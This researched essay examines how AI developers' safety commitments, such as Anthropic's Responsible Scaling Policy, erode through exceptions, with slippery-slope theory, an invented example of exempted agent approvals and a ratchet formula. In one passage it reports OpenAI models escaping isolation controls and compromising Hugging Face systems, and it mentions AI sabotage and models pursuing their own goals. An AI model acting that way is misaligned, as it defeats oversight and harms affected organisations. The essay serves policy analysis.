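# How AI safety commitments erode through individually reasonable exceptions

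## What AI developers have promised, and what counts as an exception

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers to do or not do something for the sake of safety, such as testing a model before release, monitoring how people use it, or stopping work on it if it proves too dangerous. Most of these promises concern oversight, meaning the checks that let people see, approve, stop or reverse what an AI system does. Developers began publishing detailed commitments in 2023 and have revised them many times since, often for reasons that made sense at the time. Even so, enough reasonable exceptions can leave a promise that requires very little. Researchers disagree about whether this has been happening and what drives it.

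### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Most of the promises are in safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the UK and Republic of Korea governments. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in early 2025, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*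 (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR.

These documents were voluntary, and in part still are. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish a justification within thirty days of any material change. But developers still write their own frameworks and can change them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) closely examines the duty to justify changes.

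The main device in a framework is the if-then commitment, a developer's promise to apply a given safeguard or pause if a model reaches a stated capability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and is married to Anthropic's president. In his example, the "if", or tripwire, is that the model can coach a malicious person without expert training well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that coaching, and must store the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone could copy and run, where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

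Part of the promise's appeal is that people who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can all sign it. Anyone who thinks the danger is decades off expects it to require some testing and little else. The weak point is measurement, because the experiment that would settle the matter would mean letting novices build a weapon. Developers instead rely on easier stand-in tests and leave a margin for error. The promise therefore depends on how well somebody judges whether the stand-in is good enough and the safeguard strong enough.

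In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which obliged the company to apply stronger safeguards.

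### What the promises cover

Testing before release is the most familiar promise. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey set out when or how often the developer will evaluate its models. Some developers now want checks to start earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

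Human approval can apply to a system's individual actions or to a whole model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a "human in the loop" in its glossary as someone who reviews and approves a system's actions before the system carries them out. Nvidia's framework, for example, applies approval to models. It scores their risk from one to five, and requires approval from a business unit leader at four and from an independent committee at five. A company could keep requiring approval for models while almost entirely dropping approval for actions.

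Some commitments cover monitoring models while they run. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised automated detection of misuse for its more dangerous future models. It also said it would log internal use, keep the logs for at least thirty days, and search them for harmful activity, including unexpected attempts by the AI to act in the real world. Three years later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described sealed-off computing environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards that block misuse after release.

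Outside review has been the weakest of these promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, as of February 2026, there were no standardised external audits, and outside assessments of whether developers kept to their frameworks remained limited. That has begun to change. In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside organisations, including METR, that would examine its models and monitoring from the inside (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Anthropic has made a similar commitment.

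A commitment to pause can apply to a model's release or to its development. Nine frameworks in METR's survey contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing for a slower pace (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). These positions are consistent because the announced pause applied to release, but a reader who hears only the word "pause" could easily think it applied to development.

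### The pause clause of 2023

Anthropic's first policy, for example, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Each level required certain protections, and Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its "scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for a model's level. Scaling here means making models more capable, through either more computing power or better algorithms. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

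Read alone, the "and/or" would let Anthropic keep training a model and only delay its release, but other passages close that gap. Anthropic committed to testing for the next level's capabilities every three months and each time a model's effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as extra computing power) quadrupled. It aimed to set its tests to trigger about a sixfold increase in effective compute before the actual danger point, so that a model could not pass that point between two rounds of testing.

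If a model triggered a test before the protections were ready, training would stop while staff assessed the model. If it was close to the next level, training could resume only after Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If it had already reached that level, the company would lock down the weights immediately and executives would consider deleting them. If staff concluded that the test had been too cautious, they would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. This last option is reasonable because tests can be wrong, but it also means a pause can lead to a revision of the policy. Anthropic itself would make the decision, and its board would approve any change to the text.

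### Four ways a promise shrinks

An exception is a class of cases to which a commitment does not apply. Anthropic's documents contain an example of each of the main ways exceptions arise, partly because the company publishes so much of its revision history.

Commitments erode most visibly through written exemptions. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, provided that AI could help in the defence and that the company consulted governments first. It also let vetted users, such as cancer researchers, work with capabilities too dangerous for general release. A much broader exemption can nullify the commitments altogether. Karnofsky describes one, an "escape clause" under which a developer may drop its commitments if a rival who ignores them is close to building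 more capable models.

A one-off waiver exempts someone from a rule once without changing the rule. In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to switch off its misuse-detection tools for extremely low-risk uses that involved its own personnel, negotiating each case separately. A few such waivers change little, but if the company granted them routinely, the footnote would matter more than the rule.

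A narrower definition is harder to spot because the obligation looks the same. In May 2025 Anthropic amended another footnote, in its level 3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it had to stop. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the company still promised strong security but against fewer people. Definitions can also become vaguer. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. Zhu found that a later version kept the phrase "substantially accelerating" but dropped the figure.

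Finally, a company can depart from its written commitment without changing the text. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of them had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk minimal. It then extended the interval to six months, a much larger change than the three-day delay, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

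### Erosion, repeal and breach

A commitment erodes when it comes to cover or require less without its developer deciding to abandon it. The baseline for judging this is the commitment as first published, because each revision tends to look small compared with the version just before it. Anthropic's emergency clause was there from the start, so the clause itself is not erosion, but stretching "emergency" to cover an ordinary commercial race would be.

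Zhu offers a workable test for what counts as a fall, treating a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer must disclose, or what consequence follows. A change in strength is easy to overlook. For example, OpenAI's first framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the second version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

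An exception differs from an open repeal, in which the developer publicly withdraws the promise and takes the criticism. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which loosened several unilateral commitments and defended the loosening at length, was partly an open repeal. An exception also differs from a plain breach, in which the promise stands and the developer fails to keep it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that had by then signed the Seoul commitments had not published the framework they promised.

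A breach gradually becomes erosion when an organisation starts to treat that kind of lapse as allowed. Anthropic's late evaluations were technically a small breach, but if they had kept running late and nobody had objected, lateness would have become an exception in practice. Vague wording makes it harder to tell breach from erosion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so loosely worded that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

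### Why people ask for exceptions

Speed is the plainest reason for making exceptions. A programmer whose AI assistant asks permission before every command will probably click "always allow" within a few hours. Developers face the same temptation with more money at stake. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

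People sometimes justify an exception on grounds of reliability, arguing that a check misfires or spoils the work. For example, people take the battery out of a smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast. Anthropic made a reasonable argument of this kind for less frequent evaluations, since hurried tests can miss things.

The argument from defence is that people protecting a system need the same dangerous abilities as those attacking it. A bank's security staff may want an AI model to try breaking into the bank before a criminal does, and a model that refuses the criminal will refuse the staff too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "putting advanced AI into defenders' hands" for this reason. In the same document, OpenAI reports that its own models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company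 that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test their hacking ability.

### Three views and what each predicts

On the accumulation view, each exception makes the next easier to justify, so a commitment gradually weakens without anyone choosing that result. On the learning view, the first frameworks were guesses, and developers learn which requirements are useful by revising them. Karnofsky described early work on these frameworks as "experimenting and prototyping". On the pressure view, rivals and governments determine which promises survive, however well a company drafts them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the case about rivals, arguing that once one laboratory weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following.

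| View | Direction of change | Spread of exceptions | Do withdrawn safeguards return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Mostly downward, in small steps | From the first case to neighbouring ones, with each exception serving as precedent | Rarely, even after the original reason has gone |
| Learning | Both ways, following test results and experience | Little; exceptions stay with the cases that justified them | Yes, when evidence shows a need |
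| Pressure | Whichever way the strongest outside push points | From one developer to its competitors | Yes, once the pressure changes |

Evidence that commitments have weakened would not by itself do much to distinguish the accumulation view from the pressure view, because both predict weakening when rivals are gaining ground. Whether commitments recover after the pressure lifts is more informative. If exceptions work as a ratchet, meaning they are easier to add than to remove, commitments should stay weak even then. Government pressure makes this harder to judge, since a defence ministry may want fewer limits and a regulator may want more.

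Learning and pressure are harder to distinguish, because a bad incident produces both. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability when describing stronger monitoring and security. The company had learned something, but it had also been publicly embarrassed. Cases where only one of the two was present are cleaner tests, such as a developer restoring a safeguard because of its own results, without a scandal or a request from a regulator.

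## The view that exceptions accumulate until little is left

People who hold the accumulation view can concede that every exception was sensible at the time. They need only show that one exception makes the next more likely, and that no comparable pressure restores the commitment.

Lawyers call this argument the slippery slope. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, defined it in *Slippery Slopes* (1985) as the claim that permitting one case ("the instant case") will lead to a worse one ("the danger case") or make it more likely. Eugene Volokh adopted this broad definition in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) and asked how the first decision could have such an effect. Neither of them requires the first decision to compel the second. A company that lets an AI agent restart a crashed server without approval can still require approval before the agent deletes a backup, but the first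 exception may make it less likely to do so.

Schauer attributed much of the danger to changes of personnel, since the person who applies a principle is often not the person who framed it. The engineer who wrote the server exception knows why it stopped at servers, but when a colleague asks a successor why databases are any different, the successor has only the wording to go on.

Schauer's later article "Exceptions" (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991) argued that an exception does not differ logically from a limit built into the rule itself. Which one a drafter uses depends largely on the words available. For example, "approve every action except restarts" and "approve every action that changes data" may cover the same cases. Measuring how much a commitment has shrunk therefore requires looking at what it covers, because counting "except" clauses will miss many limits built into the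 rule.

### Why each request looks small

Someone who asks for an exception normally compares it with the current rule. Anthropic moved its testing interval from three months to six, so a manager who now suggested nine would be asking for three extra months, although the interval would be triple the original one.

Volokh calls the general pattern small change tolerance. People have limited time, so they ignore minor changes or defer to the experts who seem to be in charge of them. Journalists prefer to cover a novel change rather than the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. Colleagues who object to every small change get a reputation for being petty or extreme, which most people want to avoid. The usual image is a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies, though Volokh notes that real frogs may not do this. Ignoring a change that really is small can be reasonable, since studying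 it closely may take more effort than the change is worth. Whether people also fail to notice gradual change is a separate, psychological question.

Earlier exceptions can also make a new one look moderate. Volokh describes an experiment in which people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the experimenters added an expensive third camera, people preferred the mid-priced one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. By the same logic, letting the coding agents work unsupervised sounds radical in a company where people approve everything agents do, but it sounds like a compromise once the research agents work unsupervised and somebody has proposed the same for all the others.

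The benefits of an exception also appear sooner than its harms and are easier to measure. A team that no longer waits for approvals can report within a week how many hours it saved. Suppose the exception also raises the yearly chance of a serious accident by half, from 1% to 1.5%. More than 98% of years will still pass without an accident, and the exception will look like a success. Volokh describes this as the erroneous evaluation slope, in which people credit a policy with good results it didn't cause, or overlook harms that are diffuse or slow to appear, and then extend the policy. The problem is worse when the people judging the policy are the ones who pushed for it, as they often are inside a company.

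Finally, no one may be responsible for tracking the exceptions as a whole. A product manager can approve one for speed, an operations manager another for overnight work, and the head of security a third for incidents. Each knows their own case well and has little reason to investigate the others. No one is hiding the total, but it doesn't appear on any of the forms. The situation closely fits Volokh's account of rational ignorance, in which people sensibly decline to learn about matters where their effort would change little.

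### How one exception helps the next

One exception can lead to another partly because people have to give reasons for granting it. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, point out that in law, ethics and public policy one action rarely leads directly to another, because actions usually need a justification. A justification is easy to reuse. If a company exempts one team because it is experienced and has had no accidents, every other experienced team without accidents can make the same argument.

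Volokh distinguishes two ways this happens. In one, the equality slope, some people prefer either extreme to the mixed position because treating similar cases differently seems unfair to them. Volokh offers assisted suicide in the Netherlands as a possible real example. Dutch courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die, then extended this to patients with unbearable suffering who were not terminally ill, and then to a patient whose suffering was mental. By 1994 the exemption covered a physically healthy woman of fifty whose pain came partly from the death of her two sons, because the courts reasoned that the source of the suffering did not matter. Someone may approve of each ruling and still see that the courts did not keep to the original limit.

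A company could also answer a fairness complaint by withdrawing the first team's exemption instead of granting another, which would treat the teams just as equally. On the accumulation view, this seldom happens because the exempt team would lose something it already has, while the complaining team would gain nothing.

In an attitude-altering slope, an exception changes what people think is right. People follow what Volokh calls the is-ought heuristic, assuming that if the authorities allow something, it is probably all right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court accepted that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people on both sides took the telephone ruling as correct and argued only over how closely the two kinds of tracking compared. Volokh also cites a survey in which support for racial preferences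 in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers mentioned that Congress had enacted them.

Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where the subject is complex, few people have firm opinions, and most people trust the institution that decides. Agent permissions inside a technology company fit this description. A new employee who finds that the deployment agents run without approval will probably assume that someone competent looked into it.

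It is less clear how many exceptions a rule can take before people stop treating it as a rule. *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions*, a forum post prompted by the problem of giving up cookies and then coming across the best cookies in the state, advises treating a single exception as fatal to the rule. That may work for a personal resolution, but Volokh's account is more believable for institutions. In his account, people can absorb a first exception, and perhaps a second, and still think of the rule as the normal case. Later they may lose track of what the rule was for, or conclude that the exceptions are now the rule. Volokh quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in 1991 that the requirement for police to get a warrant had become "so riddled with exceptions that it was basically unrecognizable". Exceptions that share one obvious rationale, such as an immediate emergency, do less damage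 because people can still state the rule in a sentence.

Some intermediate rules are also hard to administer, which creates pressure to replace them with broader ones. Volokh calls this an administration cost slope. If an exception covers only "trusted teams", someone has to decide which teams to trust, review the list and explain refusals. Once this work becomes tiresome, trusting everyone above a certain grade will look easier.

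### Why going back costs more than staying

Cost is a separate mechanism that can work even if nobody treats the first exception as a precedent. Volokh illustrates it with street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras but no face recognition or permanent archive, and 60% want the full system, but 30% of each of the last two groups would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for the full system then gets only 42% of the vote and fails, while a proposal for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. A few years later the cameras have been paid for, so the objection about expense is gone and the upgrade passes with 60%, even though nobody's principles have changed. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped to bring about the result they liked least.

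There are many equivalents in the oversight of AI agents. To let one team's agents work unsupervised, engineers must build automatic permissions, logs and a way to undo mistakes. Once these tools exist, giving them to a second team takes little extra work. Meanwhile, the company loses its capacity to approve every action. If each approval takes thirty seconds, approving 10,000 actions a day takes about 83 hours, or ten people working full shifts. When exceptions cut the number to 2,835, three people can do it. The other seven find different work, and after a year or so the company has to recruit and train replacements before it can restore the rule, even if everybody agrees that it should.

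Those seven people were also the rule's natural defenders. Volokh's political power slope depends on this kind of change in who has a stake. In his hypothetical example, half the voters own guns and 80% of owners oppose a handgun ban, while 75% of non-owners favour one, so the ban loses with 47.5% support. A tiresome training requirement gradually reduces the owners to 40% of voters. The ban now has 53% support, although neither group has changed its views. A vote on restoring the old rule would shift in much the same way in a company with fewer reviewers and more exempt teams.

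Perceived strength also matters. Volokh argues that legislators seldom know how powerful a lobby really is, so they judge it by whether it won last time, and one defeat makes another more likely. This is a political momentum slope. Similarly, managers who see the safety team lose an argument about overnight runs may reasonably conclude that they can win the one about security tools.

Some of Volokh's mechanisms would help protect a safety commitment. Once a rule exists, people who were lukewarm about it may support strict enforcement because they dislike seeing others flout it. Volokh calls this an enforcement need slope and gives the example of a lightly enforced marijuana ban. An engineer who never cared much for approvals might be annoyed to find half the company dodging them and ask for the loopholes to be closed. A first defeat can also rouse a rule's supporters. The view that exceptions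 accumulate therefore depends on the forces that weaken a commitment usually being stronger than those that protect it, which a list of mechanisms cannot establish.

### Four exceptions to one approval rule

In an invented example, a company requires people to approve all 10,000 actions that its AI agents take each day, then makes four exceptions. The first, for speed, exempts 40% of the actions. The second exempts 25% of the remainder so that overnight jobs can run without waiting for someone to wake up. The third, for responding to security incidents, exempts 10% of what is left. The fourth, for trusted teams, exempts 30% of what is left after that, so people now approve only 2,835 actions a day.

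Together, the four exceptions leave 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 28%, of the original 10,000 daily approvals, which is 2,835 a day. Each sponsor could truthfully have said that most of the approvals in place at the time would remain: 60% after the first exception, then 75%, 90% and 70%. Counting the approvals each exception removes hardly helps, because later exceptions have fewer left to remove. The exception for trusted teams removes 1,215 approvals a day because it came last, but would have removed 3,000 if it had come first. Only a comparison with the original 10,000 shows that almost three quarters of the checks are gone.

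Even the 28% figure may overstate how much protection the rule still gives, because exceptions don't fall on actions at random. Security staff ask for freedom to do exactly the things that would be alarming if anyone else did them, and the most trusted teams tend to have the widest access. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, such as changing who has access to a system, deleting backups or running code that attacks a network. People would still approve about 142 of these if exceptions were random, but the actual number may be lower.

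| After the exception for | Actions people still approve | Dangerous actions people still approve |
|---|---|---|
| (no exceptions yet) | 10,000 | 500 |
| Speed | 6,000 | 400 |
| Overnight reliability | 4,500 | 325 |
| Security response | 4,050 | 125 |
| Trusted teams | 2,835 | 25 |

On these figures, people still approve 28% of the actions but only 5% of the dangerous ones. The security exception covers the fewest actions of the four, 450 a day, but harms oversight the most because 200 of those actions are dangerous. It would look the least important on a dashboard that reported the percentage of actions with human approval.

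The dangerous actions could equally be distributed in the company's favour. If all four exceptions covered only routine work, such as reading files and running tests, all 500 dangerous actions would be among the 2,835 that still need human approval, and people might review them more carefully with fewer trivial requests to click through. A fall from 100% to 28% could therefore mean losing all of the protection that mattered or none of it. Critics who cite the number of exceptions as proof of decline and developers who cite the number of remaining checks as proof of safety both overlook which actions are still checked.

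### The ratchet as a formula

In the example, nobody restores a check. Real organisations sometimes do, so the long-run result depends on how quickly they lose checks compared with how quickly they restore them.

Suppose a commitment has many clauses and the company reviews all of them at regular intervals. At each review, a clause still in force has probability p of becoming exempt, and an exempt clause has probability q of returning to force. If x is the share of clauses that are exempt before a review, the expected share afterwards is x + p(1 − x) − qx. That stops changing when the flow out of the rule equals the flow back in, or p(1 − x) = qx, which happens at x = p/(p + q). Each review closes a fraction p + q of the remaining gap to that level. Starting with no exemptions, the expected exempt share after n reviews is therefore:

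p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^n)

If p = 0.10 and q = 0.02, then at each review a live clause has a one in ten chance of becoming exempt, and an exempt clause has a one in fifty chance of becoming live again. After five reviews 39% of the clauses are exempt, and in the long run 83% are. No single review makes a dramatic change, since the first is expected to exempt a tenth of the clauses and later ones fewer.

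If q, the probability that an exempt clause is restored, equals p, the probability that a clause in force is exempted, half the clauses end up exempt. The size of the two probabilities affects only how long this takes. Every clause began in force, so the exempt share could only rise from its starting point. A commitment can thus lose half its coverage without a ratchet, even when exempting and restoring are equally easy. To keep the exempt share down to a tenth, q would have to be nine times p.

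| Reviews | Exempt share if nothing is restored (q = 0) | If q = 0.02 | If q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 77% | 49% |
| Long run | 100% | 83% | 50% |

With p at 0.10 throughout, the three columns are close together after five reviews and far apart after twenty, so it is hard to tell a severe ratchet from an even-handed process by looking only at how far a young commitment has shrunk. An old commitment can also mislead. Once 83 clauses in 100 are exempt, each review on average exempts 1.7 of the remaining 17 and restores 1.7 of the 83. An observer who arrived then would count equal numbers of exemptions and restorations, and could easily report that the process was in balance.

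The formula assumes that p and q stay constant and that clauses don't influence each other, but the mechanisms above contradict both assumptions. Precedent should raise p as exceptions accumulate, and the loss of staff and tools should lower q over time. If p rose to 0.20 and q fell to 0.01, the long-run exempt share would be 95%. A public scandal could instead lower p and raise q. The formula also counts all clauses equally, so, like the percentage of approved actions, it doesn't reflect how much each one matters.

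### Do slope arguments prove too much?

The standard objection is that an argument of this form can be made against anything. Creating a police force may lead to arming it, and armed police have led to a police state in some places, yet hardly anyone opposes having police. Volokh quotes a Delaware court that complained in 1837 of reasoning that would "break down every useful institution of man". Applied to AI oversight, the argument would forbid letting an agent restart a server at three in the morning because an agent might someday launch a cyberattack unsupervised.

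Schauer recognised that the slippery slope argument can also be made against refusing exceptions. A company that refuses them all may find that its staff evade the rule, or that its executives abolish it after the first expensive outage. Fear of a slippery slope also does harm even when the feared erosion never happens. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases where people reject a change that most of them consider good because some fear what it will lead to. If a company blocks an urgent security patch because it worries about setting a precedent, it becomes less safe, at least in the short term. It therefore matters whether companies can grant exceptions in ways that keep them limited.

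LaFollette also argues, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, that slippery slope arguments sound suggestive even when their details are vague or missing, and that there is usually a better argument for the same point. This is a fair criticism of much writing about AI companies, where writers often say "it starts with one exception" instead of giving an explanation. A good way to test whether a slope argument has any content is to ask who would grant the next exception and why they would be more willing to do so than before.

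A more optimistic objection is that people who can distinguish two cases today will still be able to distinguish them next year. *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* lists this among the standard replies to slippery slope arguments. Its weakness is that it assumes the same people will be deciding. In the camera example, the voters who wanted only plain cameras could always tell a camera from a face-recognition system, but they were outvoted by others who saw the difference equally well and didn't mind. Similarly, a company may still be able to refuse the fifth exception when none of the people now making the decision want to.

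The best reply to the charge that the accumulation view proves too much is to limit the view to the empirical claim, which may be false, that p is high and q is low in some settings. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, draws this lesson from Schauer, using income tax as its example. The power to tax would in theory allow a rate of 100%, but no government has a reason to wreck its own economy, so there is no slippery slope and p is close to zero. Exceptions to AI oversight are different because almost everyone who asks for one stands to gain from it immediately. Volokh similarly considers six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible, both of which depend on registration making confiscation cheaper or legally easier.

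The weakness of this reply is that the mechanisms alone settle very little. Volokh illustrates them mostly with hypothetical cases because, he explains, it is generally very hard to tell whether a first step caused a later one or whether the later one would have happened anyway. The difficulty is acute for AI developers, because steady pressure from rivals could also produce a high p. Stronger evidence would be a rise in p for neighbouring clauses soon after a first exemption, while outside pressure stayed the same.

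The restoration rate is easier to test, even with a short record. Suppose ten clauses have become exempt and the company has since reviewed them five times without restoring any. The chance of that would be about 0.5% if q were 0.10, and 36% if q were 0.02. Even a record that short could be strong evidence against an even-handed process, provided someone had kept a list of what the original commitment covered.

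## The view that revising commitments is learning

People who see revision as learning argue that some clauses were mistakes from the start, because developers wrote the first safety frameworks before they had dangerous models to test or strong safeguards to try out. They object that a list of exempt clauses treats every removal as a loss. The fullest case for this view is the argument for version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause.

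Some of the 2023 promises look like guesses. For example, Anthropic had aimed to leave a sixfold margin between its tests and the danger point. A year later it admitted that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish one. Version 2.0 of the policy dropped the number. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company also stopped treating early signs of self-replication as an automatic trigger for level 3 safeguards, because it no longer thought that ability was dangerous enough to need them.

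### What the policy required before

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. As in 2023, it had to stop if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

Anthropic had activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers, which are AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had left level 4 largely undefined, but Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says people generally took it to include protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years.

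A separate threshold covered AI that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard for the industry if other developers don't.

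| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the level 3 protections or improve them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Helping expert teams make new kinds of such weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state-level theft |
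| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, and how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating research, above all AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and submit risk reports to outside review | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

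In the first row, Anthropic makes a real commitment to keep existing protections. In the lower rows, its plans differ widely from the recommendations for the industry. On sabotage, for instance, the industry should show that its systems are safe, while Anthropic promises to publish what it knows about its own systems.

Two new kinds of document support the plan. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are public and the company says it will grade itself on them, but they are not hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from all its public models and some internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the company decides to proceed partly because competitors' models would pose the danger anyway, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term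 Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors.

Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the public version omitted too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. Anthropic then had to give the reviewers a nearly complete copy and ask them to publish their comments within thirty days. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers could have a financial interest in the company.

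An appendix also keeps a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither condition covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or secretive, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for.

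### The reasons Anthropic gave

The old policy assumed that a test would show when a model had become dangerous. In practice, Anthropic found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it had little evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act.

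Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. It had set the policy's higher levels betting that, by the time it reached them, governments would be helping with safeguards no company could build alone. RAND, a research institute, says that meeting its own highest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining level 4 so that it was easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's intent.

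Anthropic's last reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky thinks the rewrite improves safety, and he had pushed for it since February 2025. He says he would have wanted a far less ambitious first version if he had known how hard it would be to revise. Anthropic had always had the right to amend the policy, and he expected more than its details to change because it was a completely new kind of document.

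Karnofsky mainly complains that the old requirements distorted the work they were supposed to protect. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required the company to slow down or stop. That would have badly hurt the company and, in his view, done little for the public, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that the model had not crossed the threshold. He does not think they made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. He also worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew effort away from ordinary security, which involves many small, unglamorous improvements.

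Karnofsky does credit the old policy with one clear success. Making the classifiers hard to trick required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public target helped to get it. The target of Level 4 security had no such effect because nobody could see a way to achieve it quickly. He concludes that a target motivates people when it is difficult but within reach, and Anthropic tried to choose the Roadmap's goals on that basis.

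If a company could never amend its safety policy, a cautious drafter would promise only what the company could certainly deliver, and the policy would be too weak to matter. If the drafter promised more, the policy would eventually require something that almost everyone at the company considered ruinous or pointless. Staff would then comply only with the letter of the rule, or find a reason to conclude that the model had not reached the threshold at which the rule applied.

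The argument establishes that someone must be able to amend the rule, but not that this should be the company the rule binds, or that a particular amendment is a good one. Karnofsky answers the first objection by saying that changing the policy took a year of hard work, so Anthropic could hardly revise it at will. He would like revision to remain somewhat difficult, though less so than he found it.

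### Was the old promise conditional?

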